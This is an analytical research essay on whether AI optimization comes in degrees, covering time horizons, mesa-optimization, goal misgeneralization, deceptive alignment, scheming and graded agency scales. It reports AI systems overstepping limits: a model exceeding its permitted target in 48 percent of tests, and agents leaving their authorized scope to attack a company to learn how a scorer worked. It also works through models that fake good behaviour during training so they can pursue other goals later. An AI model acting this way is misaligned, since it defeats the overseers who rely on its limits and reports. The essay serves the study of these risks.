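But a horizon can't show how the agent does this. A 12-hour task might consist of 144 steps that each take a person five minutes. If any uncorrected mistake ruins the task, an agent needs about a 99.5 percent chance of getting each step right, after corrections, to succeed half the time. It could reach that by rarely making mistakes, or by getting 95 percent of steps right at first and correcting nine in ten of its errors. Changing a file halfway through the task would help distinguish these two cases, because only an agent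 that checks its work is likely to notice.

A horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster, so it doesn't show how long an agent pursues a goal. It also depends on success, so an agent can score low because it lacks skill. A capability-adjusted score, such as that of Everitt and colleagues, is a better measure of how hard the agent tries. Because the goal comes from the instructions, success is little evidence that the model has a goal of its own.

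The time-horizon scale is uneven even as a measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues that the horizons for real research work inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than METR's benchmark suggests.

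The horizon also depends on which of the three systems researchers test. METR's figures are for models running in a scaffold. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, without letting it reason in writing, and estimated a horizon of roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate comes from different tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with METR's, but it is a better guide to how much the model can work out before it writes anything.

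Longer horizons are compatible with the rise in error-incoherence on long tasks, because horizons measure how often models succeed and error-incoherence measures how inconsistent their remaining errors are. In METR's data on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its error-incoherence across all of these tasks would be only about 17 percent. The consistent failures probably came from missing skills, so they are weak evidence that the model was pursuing a wrong goal.

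### Pursuing a task beyond its limits

A more direct test of persistence is to block the permitted route to a result and see what the model does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test in which models faced difficult or impossible tasks and could go beyond the target they had permission to work on. Astra never did, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48 percent of the time when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards.

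Sol behaves like an optimizer that finds a way around an obstacle. Astra's result is harder to interpret. A model might stay within its limits because it gives up sooner or because it treats the limits as part of its goal. To find out which, the researchers would need to give Astra tasks that have a difficult but permitted solution.

The 48 percent figure also has two possible explanations. Sol might have exceeded its limits about half the time on every task, or every time on about half the tasks. Its error-incoherence would be 52 percent in the first case and 0 in the second. Only in the second case could OpenAI predict from the task alone whether Sol would exceed its limits.

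## Which steps of the mesa-optimization argument need a yes-or-no distinction

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a trained system may itself be an optimizer, and that this could be dangerous. If optimization is a matter of degree, that weakens their argument only if one of its steps needs a sharp line between optimizers and everything else. The argument has roughly five premises, though they did not number them.

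| Premise | What it requires | The premise as a matter of degree |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training may produce an optimizer | Search, by definition | Training may produce systems that do more of their optimization at run time |
| 2. Its objective may differ from the training objective | A goal, which behaviour alone can define | Another goal may predict the system's behaviour better than the training objective does, by a little or a lot |
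| 3. The two may agree in training and part later | Only learning from limited examples | The less often training separates two goals, the more easily a system can learn the wrong one |
| 4. Competence may survive the change while the intended goal does not | Robust goal-directed behaviour | The more skill a system keeps in a new situation, the further it can get towards the wrong goal |
| 5. A system that models its training may behave well for instrumental reasons | A lasting goal, knowledge of the training process, and reasoning that links them | The further ahead its goal reaches and the better it understands its training, the more it gains by behaving well for now |

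### Where the argument relies on search

Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour search when tasks are varied. In their simplified model, there are N types of task, each needing its own approach, and the training process can supply P bits of optimization power, where each bit halves the number of options left. Training has to divide the bits it spends on ready-made rules among the N types. A search procedure, by contrast, can put all its effort into the task at hand. If the network supplies x bits each time it runs, and building such a network costs f(x) bits, training should favour the x that maximizes

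(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With 2 types of task, the best x is 1, and 0.2 percent of the total optimization happens at run time. With 50 types, the best x is 25, and the share is 77 percent. In between, the best x rises steadily with the number of types, so this version of the model has no point at which the network becomes an optimizer.

The answer depends on the cost function. If any search at all requires an extra 300 bits, the best x is 0 for up to 34 types of task and jumps to 17.5 at 35. Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect something like this, since a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance. Nobody has measured f for a real network. Either way, the premise still holds as a claim about how much optimization a network does when it runs.

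The claim that the learned objective may differ from the training objective assumes less about the system's internal structure. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot tries to get as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors well until it finds a potted plant and starts vacuuming up the soil. This could happen whether the robot plans or simply moves toward dust.

Another of the paper's robots wants as little stuff as possible to exist, and cleans only because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. If it learns the truth, it will stop cleaning, although its goal hasn't changed. This example does need a goal separate from the robot's beliefs, but the premise can be true without it.

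### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett thought the argument would be better without the category of mesa-optimizers. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), he objected that the definition excludes humans, who were meant to be the standard example. He argued that people act mostly on rules of thumb, compare three or four options at most, and probably don't rank even those by an explicit objective. If humans are dangerous without meeting the definition, AI systems could be too.

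His other example is a small network that moves through a maze, earning rewards for opening chests, which requires keys. It might follow the wall until it sees a key, then move towards the key. The only selection happens in its last layer, which picks the highest-scoring move, but an observer might take the network for a planner trying to collect as many keys as possible.

Barnett preferred to talk about "malign generalization", in which a system does something so bad in deployment that people would rather it had failed completely. When a commenter asked for realistic examples of this that didn't involve mesa-optimization, he conceded that he hadn't argued the point adequately.

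One of the 2019 paper's authors replied that he would happily drop the claim that agents are optimizers. He wanted to keep the claim that a system's goals can differ from the criterion that selected it, which the term "malign generalization" leaves out. Another commenter distinguished three worries: a system might generalize badly in any way, it might competently pursue a goal other than the training objective, or it might contain an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. This commenter worried most about competent pursuit of the wrong goal, but thought most readers of the paper came away worrying about explicit search.

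The choice affects which remedies look promising. If every dangerous system stores an objective, researchers could try to find that objective and check whether it is good. That method would fail on a key-collecting network that runs on habits, because there would be no stored objective to find.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues built a version of Barnett's maze. They trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. This looks more like attraction to the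 sight of keys than like planning.

They also used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past enemies and obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In the 100,000 training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Researchers made the wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. The agent ran through it in all 114 cases. But the network's estimates of expected reward, which training uses to adjust the agent's moves, were highest just before the wall. Anyone who took those estimates for the agent's objective would have expected it to stop there.

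Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour. A system shows it if it earns little reward in a new setting but the agents-and-devices test still rates it as more likely an agent than a device. They checked this definition on scripted paths in a 20 by 20 grid. The probability of coming from an agent was more than 99.9 percent for paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and about 7 percent for paths that wandered at random unless they met a memorized route. The paper states that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization and that its experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

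Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning. On their definition, a system misgeneralizes its goal if it can do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but its behaviour there fits some other goal. The system doesn't need to represent either goal internally. They give the example of an image classifier that learned to detect rulers instead of tumours because photographs of malignant growths more often included a ruler.

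In one of their experiments, the wrong goal is a matter of degree. An agent in a grid gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. Each shield destroys one monster. The researchers trained the agent on 25-step games, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are valuable, and then tested it for 200 steps. In the longer test, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

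This agent collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step games. Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a spectrum from always preferring shields to preferring them only when monsters are around. An agent trained on 100-step games behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step games.

The CoinRun agents may also have been partly pursuing the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, making the coin invisible hardly changed the score.

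More varied training reduced the failure in both studies. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels. Shah and colleagues only needed to vary the coin's position within the last fifth of each level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) extends this argument. If only one training level in 1,000 distinguishes the intended goal from a wrong one, and every level is worth the same reward, a system that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.1 percent of its average reward, which is too little for training to correct reliably. But on that one level, its regret, the gap between the reward it earns and the most it could have earned, is as large as possible.

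The paper proves that approximately maximizing average reward allows goal misgeneralization, whereas approximately minimizing worst-case regret does not. In its experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than simply varying the levels at random, though they did not always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. The result concerns systems that behave as if they had the wrong goal, so it applies whether or not they search.

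### Do clear cases rescue the category?

Defenders of the narrow definition reply that it doesn't need an exact boundary. People can point to clear examples of optimizing algorithms, such as A*, and say they mean systems like those. This is reasonable, since "fish" is a useful category despite borderline cases like the lungfish.

The defenders also argue that optimizers fail more dangerously than systems that have memorized which actions worked in similar situations. A memorizing system may make mistakes in a new situation, but an optimizer predicts and ranks the consequences of its actions, so it can keep finding effective ways to pursue the wrong goal.

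We can test this reply on systems with only some of an optimizer's properties. Shah and colleagues describe a simple program that books flights for a customer named Alice. It learns from her past choices how much weight to give price, stops and night flights, then scores every flight on a list and books the one with the highest score. It therefore searches and has an explicit objective.

Alice dislikes stops, night flights and high prices. In both of her past choices, she took a night flight because it was the only one without stops. The program learns a negative weight for stops, but it also learns positive weights for night flights and high prices, because those weights predict her past choices as well as her real preferences do. When it later chooses between a cheap daytime flight and an expensive night flight, both without stops, it books the night flight. The harm is limited to a bad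 booking, because the program can only choose from the list it receives.

In another of their examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points, even though it could observe its own rewards. The agent may not have been doing any search, yet it scored far worse than it would have by wandering at random.

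Search with an explicit objective is therefore not enough to make a wrong goal very dangerous, and a wrong goal can do more harm than incompetence even in a system that is not known to search. Shah and colleagues' most extreme hypothetical case suggests that how well the system understands the world also matters. They imagine an AI that writes code and whose goal is for people to click the "merge" button that accepts it. At first, the best way to achieve this is to write useful code. Once the AI understands the world well enough, it breaks into financial systems, steals money and bribes people to click.

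A system acting only on habits formed in training would have kept producing code. The danger in this story comes from the ability to work out an effective plan that training never rewarded, and the access to carry it out. Search is the best-known way to find such plans, so the defenders have good reason to pay special attention to clear optimizers. But this ability comes in degrees, and researchers can test how well a system finds new routes to a goal without first agreeing on whether it searches. The power-seeking theorem about retargetable decision rules doesn't assume internal search either.

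A commenter on Barnett's essay used three prisoners to show how little explicit optimization might be needed. Alice thinks only about escape, Bob plans his escape for an hour a day, and Carol makes no plans but would walk out through an open door. If the prison has five independent layers of security, each 90 percent reliable, Carol has a 99.999 percent chance of staying inside. Alice and Bob are much more likely to escape because they look for a plan that defeats all five layers together.

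Bob spends most of his day like Carol, but as a security risk he is closer to Alice. The example is a good argument against the view that a system must be an optimizer all the time to be dangerous. It is weaker evidence for a sharp line between Bob and Carol, because a prisoner who spent a minute a day on poor plans would fall between them.

Knowing that a system searches can still help engineers make it safer. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that generate explicit targets and evaluate them before acting. A good evaluator can reject bad targets, which reduces goal misgeneralization. The paper also notes that judging a target requires knowing whether and how the agent could reach it. An error in such an agent can therefore come partly from a lack of skill and partly from a wrong goal.

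### Why deception needs more

Hubinger and colleagues call a system deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different objective later. They list three conditions for this. The system's objective must extend beyond the next change to its parameters. The system must know that training is selecting it by some criterion, and roughly what that criterion is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

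In their example, an agent plays five rounds in a 3-by-3 grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but it wants to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. Training covers only the first two rounds. If the agent goes to B in either of them, training changes its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A both times, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the remaining three rounds.

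An agent that cared only about the current round would go to B immediately. If each round instead matters to it d times as much as the one before, waiting is worth d² + d³ + d⁴ and going to B immediately is worth 1, so waiting is better only if d is above about 0.68. If the agent gradually came to care more about the future, its behaviour would change abruptly at that threshold, though it would still be the same kind of system.

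None of the three conditions mentions search, but a system without something like it would be unlikely to become deceptive. Fixed habits could send the agent to A in the first two rounds and to B afterwards. But training never rewards what the agent does after training ends, so it would produce those habits only by accident. An agent that works out the consequences of its actions could arrive at the strategy by itself.

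Deception also depends more on a represented objective than the other steps do. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between a system that has adopted the training objective as its own and one that only has information about it. The two systems can behave identically throughout training. The distinction is clearest if the system stores its objective separately from its knowledge.

Deception requires all three conditions at once, so it could be rare even if each is common. If half of all models met each condition independently, only one in eight would meet all three. But the conditions are probably not independent, because a model that understands the world well is more likely both to know about its training and to foresee when training will end.

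### Clean and messy goals

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses "schemers" to mean models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. He estimates a probability of about 25 percent that standard training would produce one. The estimate applies only to models that are somewhat better than human level, coherently goal-directed and aware of their own situation.

A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the period over which training rewards it. Carlsmith argues that such a goal could arise without any direct pressure towards it. For example, a model rewarded for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes might learn the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time. This is another case of two goals that can earn the same reward in training but lead to different behavior later.

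Carlsmith also distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. In a clean system, such as a route planner, the goal (the destination) is separate from the skills that serve it. In a messy one, a "tangled kludge of local heuristics, patterns of attention, impulses" functions as the goal. The Sokoban network, with its merged routes and scores, is closer to the messy end. Carlsmith considers it at least somewhat plausible that schemers must meet a higher standard of goal-directedness than the other kinds of model that training might produce.

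One reason is that a messy goal would be harder to protect. Training keeps adjusting a model even while it behaves well, and if the model's goals and skills aren't cleanly separated, an improvement in skill may also change the goal. Suppose the agent in the grid cares equally about all five rounds, but if it goes to A, its goal has only a probability q of surviving the first two. Going to A first then gives it an average of 3q visits to B, compared with one visit if it goes to B at once, so it should go to A first only if q is above one third.

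Scheming also takes extra work. The model has to reason from a distant goal to the usefulness of good behaviour now, and watch for a safe opportunity to stop behaving well. Carlsmith thinks this could noticeably reduce its performance in training. A messy system might also do this reasoning only some of the time, and training would correct it whenever it failed to do so and misbehaved.

A messy system can still deceive. People's goals are probably messy in this sense, yet Carlsmith's examples of deception include politicians who pretend to care about a voter's favourite issue and job candidates who pretend to be excited about widgets. Pretending is much easier through an interview than through years of close supervision, so a messy system might pass a short test but reveal its deception in a long one.

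## Judging risk when optimization comes in degrees

Messy systems, in Carlsmith's sense, can pursue a goal in some situations and neglect it in others. Katja Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that such AI systems could do much of the work people want without becoming dangerous. ("X-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction.) If optimization is a matter of degree, the danger depends on how much of it people will build into AI systems and how much is enough to cause a disaster.

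### Useful systems with weak goals

Grace responds to the argument that advanced AI will be goal-directed and will therefore try to control everything. She accepts that this follows for many utility maximizers, which always take whichever action best serves one fixed measure of value. For example, someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could both be happy with red cubes, but they might still fight over the energy to make them. But perfect maximization takes more computation than any real system can do. Grace calls systems that push towards goals without being maximizers "pseudo-agents", and she counts people among them.

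She places a thermostat at one end of a rough spectrum, followed by a thermostat that also controls the windows, and puts near the other end a system that renovates the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 °F. She adds that a single spectrum may be too simple, because a system can evaluate its options consistently without trying to make itself more consistent.

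A "weak pseudo-agent" makes some outcome much more likely but doesn't look for new ways to achieve it. For example, a household robot might run on a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". With enough rules it could tidy the house reliably, but it wouldn't tend to invent strange ways of tidying or turn itself into a stronger agent.

Buyers have some reason to want more than this, since a system that makes its own plans saves them work. But if stronger agents often do things their users didn't intend, buyers also have a reason to avoid them. Grace expects the market to favour an intermediate level of agency, though probably a higher one than is best for society, because some of the harm is to other people. Suppose a system with agency level a is worth 10a to its buyer and does 2a² of damage, half of it to the buyer. The buyer gains most at level 5, where 10a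 − a² is highest, while society as a whole gains most at level 2.5, where 10a − 2a² is highest.

Grace also points out that the forces pushing AI towards stronger agency have finite strength, and that a disaster requires a minimum amount of goal-directedness; nobody has measured either quantity. For a disaster, the goals would also have to be long-term, since a player who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend the game accumulating resources. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but not overwhelmingly likely.

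### Pressure toward coherence

One reply is that weak agents may become stronger. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap. After three swaps it has the fruit it started with and three cents less. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that such losses create some pressure towards consistent preferences in systems that are already slightly goal-directed, but don't make consistency inevitable.

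In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) describes how this pressure could work. A system might revise its own preferences, its developers might select for less wasteful versions, or consistent systems might outcompete inconsistent ones. Grace was answering Rohin Shah's objection that any behaviour, even random twitching, maximizes some utility function. She compares two couples in parked cars, one enjoying a rest and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument. A conflict inside an AI system could likewise lead to a change in its behaviour, even if an observer could describe its present behaviour as coherent. With less conflict, the system would waste less effort and push harder towards its goals.

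This answers Shah's objection, but the strength of the pressure is still unknown. Grace notes that people are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. The rule-following robot may have no preferences to revise, but its owner would have a reason to change it if it bought a ball for $15 after the owner had refused to buy one for $13.

Studies of language models give mixed evidence. According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that models' stated preferences became stronger and more coherent as the models became more capable. For each of seven models, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking of outcomes to some of the model's choices and used it to predict the rest, with an average accuracy of 94.4 percent.

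Stricter tests found more inconsistency. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied the options in graded steps, so a coherent model's choices should shift steadily in one direction. The choices showed an ordered trend in 77.2 percent of the sets of comparisons, but the measure of strictly steady change averaged 59.5 percent and ranged from 10.1 to 80.1 percent.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether random noise around one ranking could explain such inconsistencies. If it could, a model that chooses A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time should choose A over C at least 80 percent of the time. Every model broke this rule significantly on every dataset. The models therefore resemble the arguing couple more than a single person who sometimes makes mistakes.

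Even a consistent ranking of preferences may have little influence on what a model does. *AI Revealed Preferences* reports that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. The pressure toward coherence may be real, but these results are weak evidence that it has already produced agents with one strong goal.

### Competition and harm without a single goal

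Competition could favour stronger agents even if their preferences stay inconsistent. A commenter on Grace's essay argues that an AI told to accumulate money will earn more than one told to behave like a human investor. Competition can also make the task harder. A campaign might win an election with a system that places advertisements by familiar methods, but if its opponent has an equally good system, it needs one that finds new ones. A system that reliably does what no person can must find methods that people haven't thought of, and some of those could be harmful.

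This is a good reply for difficult tasks, but it doesn't apply to tidying a house. It also assumes that developers will deploy such systems before they can control them. Developers would presumably avoid a system they knew to be harmful, so the worry is mainly about harm they notice too late.

A system may also do great harm without having one consistent goal. People are pseudo-agents by Grace's definition, yet they have driven many species to extinction, usually while pursuing other goals. Grace compares AI systems to corporations, which seek power and have inconsistent goals but remain under some control. Critics answer that corporations are made up of people, which limits how capable and well coordinated corporations can become, and that AI systems may not have these limits. In one case, AI agents left their authorized scope and attacked another company. METR reported in August 2026 that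 they apparently did so mainly to learn how an evaluation's scorer worked. The attack caused harm whether or not those agents count as optimizers.

### How a weak bias adds up

A hypothetical example shows how much a weak tendency can achieve over time. A system takes steps of equal size, each with a 0.525 probability of going in one fixed direction and a 0.475 probability of going in the opposite direction. The net bias is 0.525 − 0.475, or 0.05 per step. After n steps, the expected drift is 0.05n, and the standard deviation of the final position is about √n.

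After 100 steps, the expected drift is 5 and the spread is about 10, so the system is behind its starting point about 27 percent of the time. Drift overtakes spread at about 400 steps. After 10,000 steps, the drift is 500, the spread is about 100, and the chance of being behind is less than one in 3 million. A plan that fails if any of its 20 steps is wrong needs very reliable steps, but in this example a wrong step only slows the drift.

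An evaluator who watched 100 steps could easily mistake the system for one that moves at random. But if the effects of separate runs add up, 100 copies that take 100 steps each will together drift as far as one copy that takes 10,000.

| Assumption changed | Expected drift after 10,000 steps | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | About 100 |
| Each run of 100 steps goes entirely one way | 500 | About 1,000 |
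| A coin toss resets the favoured direction every 100 steps | 0 | About 112 |
| Someone undoes 1 percent of the displacement at each step | 5 | About 7 |

In the second row, errors are no longer independent. If one misunderstanding sends the system the wrong way for 100 steps, 10,000 steps contain only 100 independent choices, and drift is again half the spread. Error-incoherence can't rule this out because it measures how errors vary between runs, not between steps.

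In the third row, the direction is no longer fixed. A model that switches to a new user's goal every 100 steps may have no overall drift, even if it pursues each goal as steadily as before.

In the last row, a small regular correction stops the drift almost completely. This supports Grace's view that people can live with weakly goal-directed systems, but the correction requires someone to notice the displacement and know which way to push. It would also be less reliable against a system that could hide its displacement or resist being pushed back.

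The example models gradual side effects better than it models a plan to seize power. A news feed that slightly favours angry articles could have a large effect over millions of choices without finding any new way to reach a goal.

### Drawing a line on a continuous scale

The risk of a stroke rises steadily with blood pressure, with no threshold at which the danger begins. But a doctor has to decide whether to prescribe a drug, so a cut-off is useful. In 2017, American guidelines lowered the threshold for high systolic pressure from 140 to 130 millimetres of mercury, which reclassified millions of people without any change in their health. This was possible because the cut-off depends on a judgement about when treatment does more good than harm.

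A car travelling at 31 miles per hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 29, but a limit of 30 is easy for drivers to follow and the police to enforce. An instruction to drive as safely as conditions allow would cause far more disputes.

A rule for AI systems could work the same way. Suppose a system's expected damage is $5,000 a year at a score of 0 and doubles with each extra point. Human review costs $20,000 a year and prevents half the damage, so it is worth paying for when the expected damage exceeds $40,000, which means a score above 3. If review costs half as much, the cut-off falls to 2. In a hospital where the same errors do ten times as much damage, every system is worth reviewing, even one that scores 0. To set these cut-offs, we need to know how damage rises with the score, but we don't need a gap between two kinds of system.

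### Graded scales for AI agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) places AI agents on a sliding scale of autonomy and argues that the more autonomous an agent is, the more control people give up. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) score autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality separately. They use these properties to profile systems as different as AlphaGo and a self-driving Waymo car, partly so that regulators don't apply identical rules to both.

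*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, September 2026) is a compendium of such scales, organized around five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. Its measures of goal-directed behaviour include the Functional Intentionality Test. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) bases this test on how courts and philosophers infer intent from conduct.

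The test gives a system 0 to 4 points for each of five properties: having a stable purpose, foreseeing consequences, acting on its own initiative, persisting over time, and reasoning consistently. The average determines the system's level. Level 1 starts at 1.0, level 2 at 2.0, level 3 at 3.0 and level 4 at 3.6. In a hypothetical example, an AI that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision scores about 3.0. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest that a lawyer should approve the key clauses it writes, because it might add one that harms the client.

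No evidence yet supports these cut-offs. Chiappetta and Mahari call them provisional and describe the test as a proposal that still needs validation. A small disagreement between evaluators could also change a system's level. If scores are whole numbers, the contract system has 15 points out of 20, and one point less would move it from level 3 to level 2.

The average also hides differences that matter. A system that scores 3 on everything averages 3.0, and so does one that scores 4 on purpose, initiative and persistence, 3 on consistency and 0 on foresight. The second would persistently act on its own initiative without anticipating the consequences. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend special limits on long tasks and self-initiated tool use for systems with this sort of imbalance, so their advice depends on the separate scores.

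Other numbers in the compendium have the same problem. One proposed standard compares the number of steps in an agent's plan with the number in a reference plan, and requires a score of at least 0.75. If the reference has 8 steps, a plan with 10 scores 0.80 and passes, while one with 11 scores 0.73 and fails. Lassiter and Bent give no data showing that plans above and below this threshold differ in usefulness or safety. They do criticize Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of generality, which counts the tasks an agent has mastered but doesn't define mastery.

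The best-supported boundaries in the compendium are probably those in the OECD's scale of autonomy. At the lowest level, the system only makes recommendations. At the next, it acts only if a person approves. Above that, it acts unless a person intervenes, and at the highest level it acts without human involvement. Each boundary changes who has to do something before an action goes ahead, so evaluators can check it without choosing a numerical threshold. However, a system's level on the scale doesn't show how dangerous it is.

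To justify a numerical cut-off, researchers would have to score many systems and record which ones later caused harm. If serious incidents occurred in 1 percent of deployments just below the cut-off and 2 percent just above it, researchers would need about 2,300 deployments in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

### A label or a profile

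If optimizers are a distinct kind of system, an evaluator can record whether a system was labeled an optimizer, which test produced the label and how often that test is wrong. A profile of the system is more useful if optimization comes in degrees.

| Entry | What to record | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | The length of task the system can complete, and the tools and memory it had | How often people should inspect its work |
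| Robustness | Each disturbance tried, and how often the system still succeeded | Whether blocking one route is likely to stop it |
| Range of goals | The goals it can pursue after a small change, including unfamiliar ones | Who should be allowed to change its instructions |
| Represented outcomes | The future events researchers could decode, and whether changing them altered its behaviour | Whether monitoring its activations could give a warning |

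Summary scores can hide important failures even within one entry. A system that succeeds under nine of ten disturbances has an average score of 0.9, even if the one it fails under is the loss of contact with its supervisor. The compendium therefore also includes a worst-case score, which would be 0 here.

The compendium's equation for consistency divides the variance between runs by p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, but the instructions beside it use 0.25 instead. For a system that succeeds in nine out of ten runs, the equation gives about −0.1 and the instructions give 0.6. If an evaluator records "9 out of 10", readers can calculate either value.

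A profile is the safer choice for an evaluator who doesn't know which view is right, because anyone can later turn it into a label by applying a cut-off, a step that can't be reversed. A collection of profiles would also help show whether optimizers are a distinct kind. The main drawback is the number of tests required. Evaluators who can't run them all should write "untested" beside the missing entries, since readers might take a blank for a low score.
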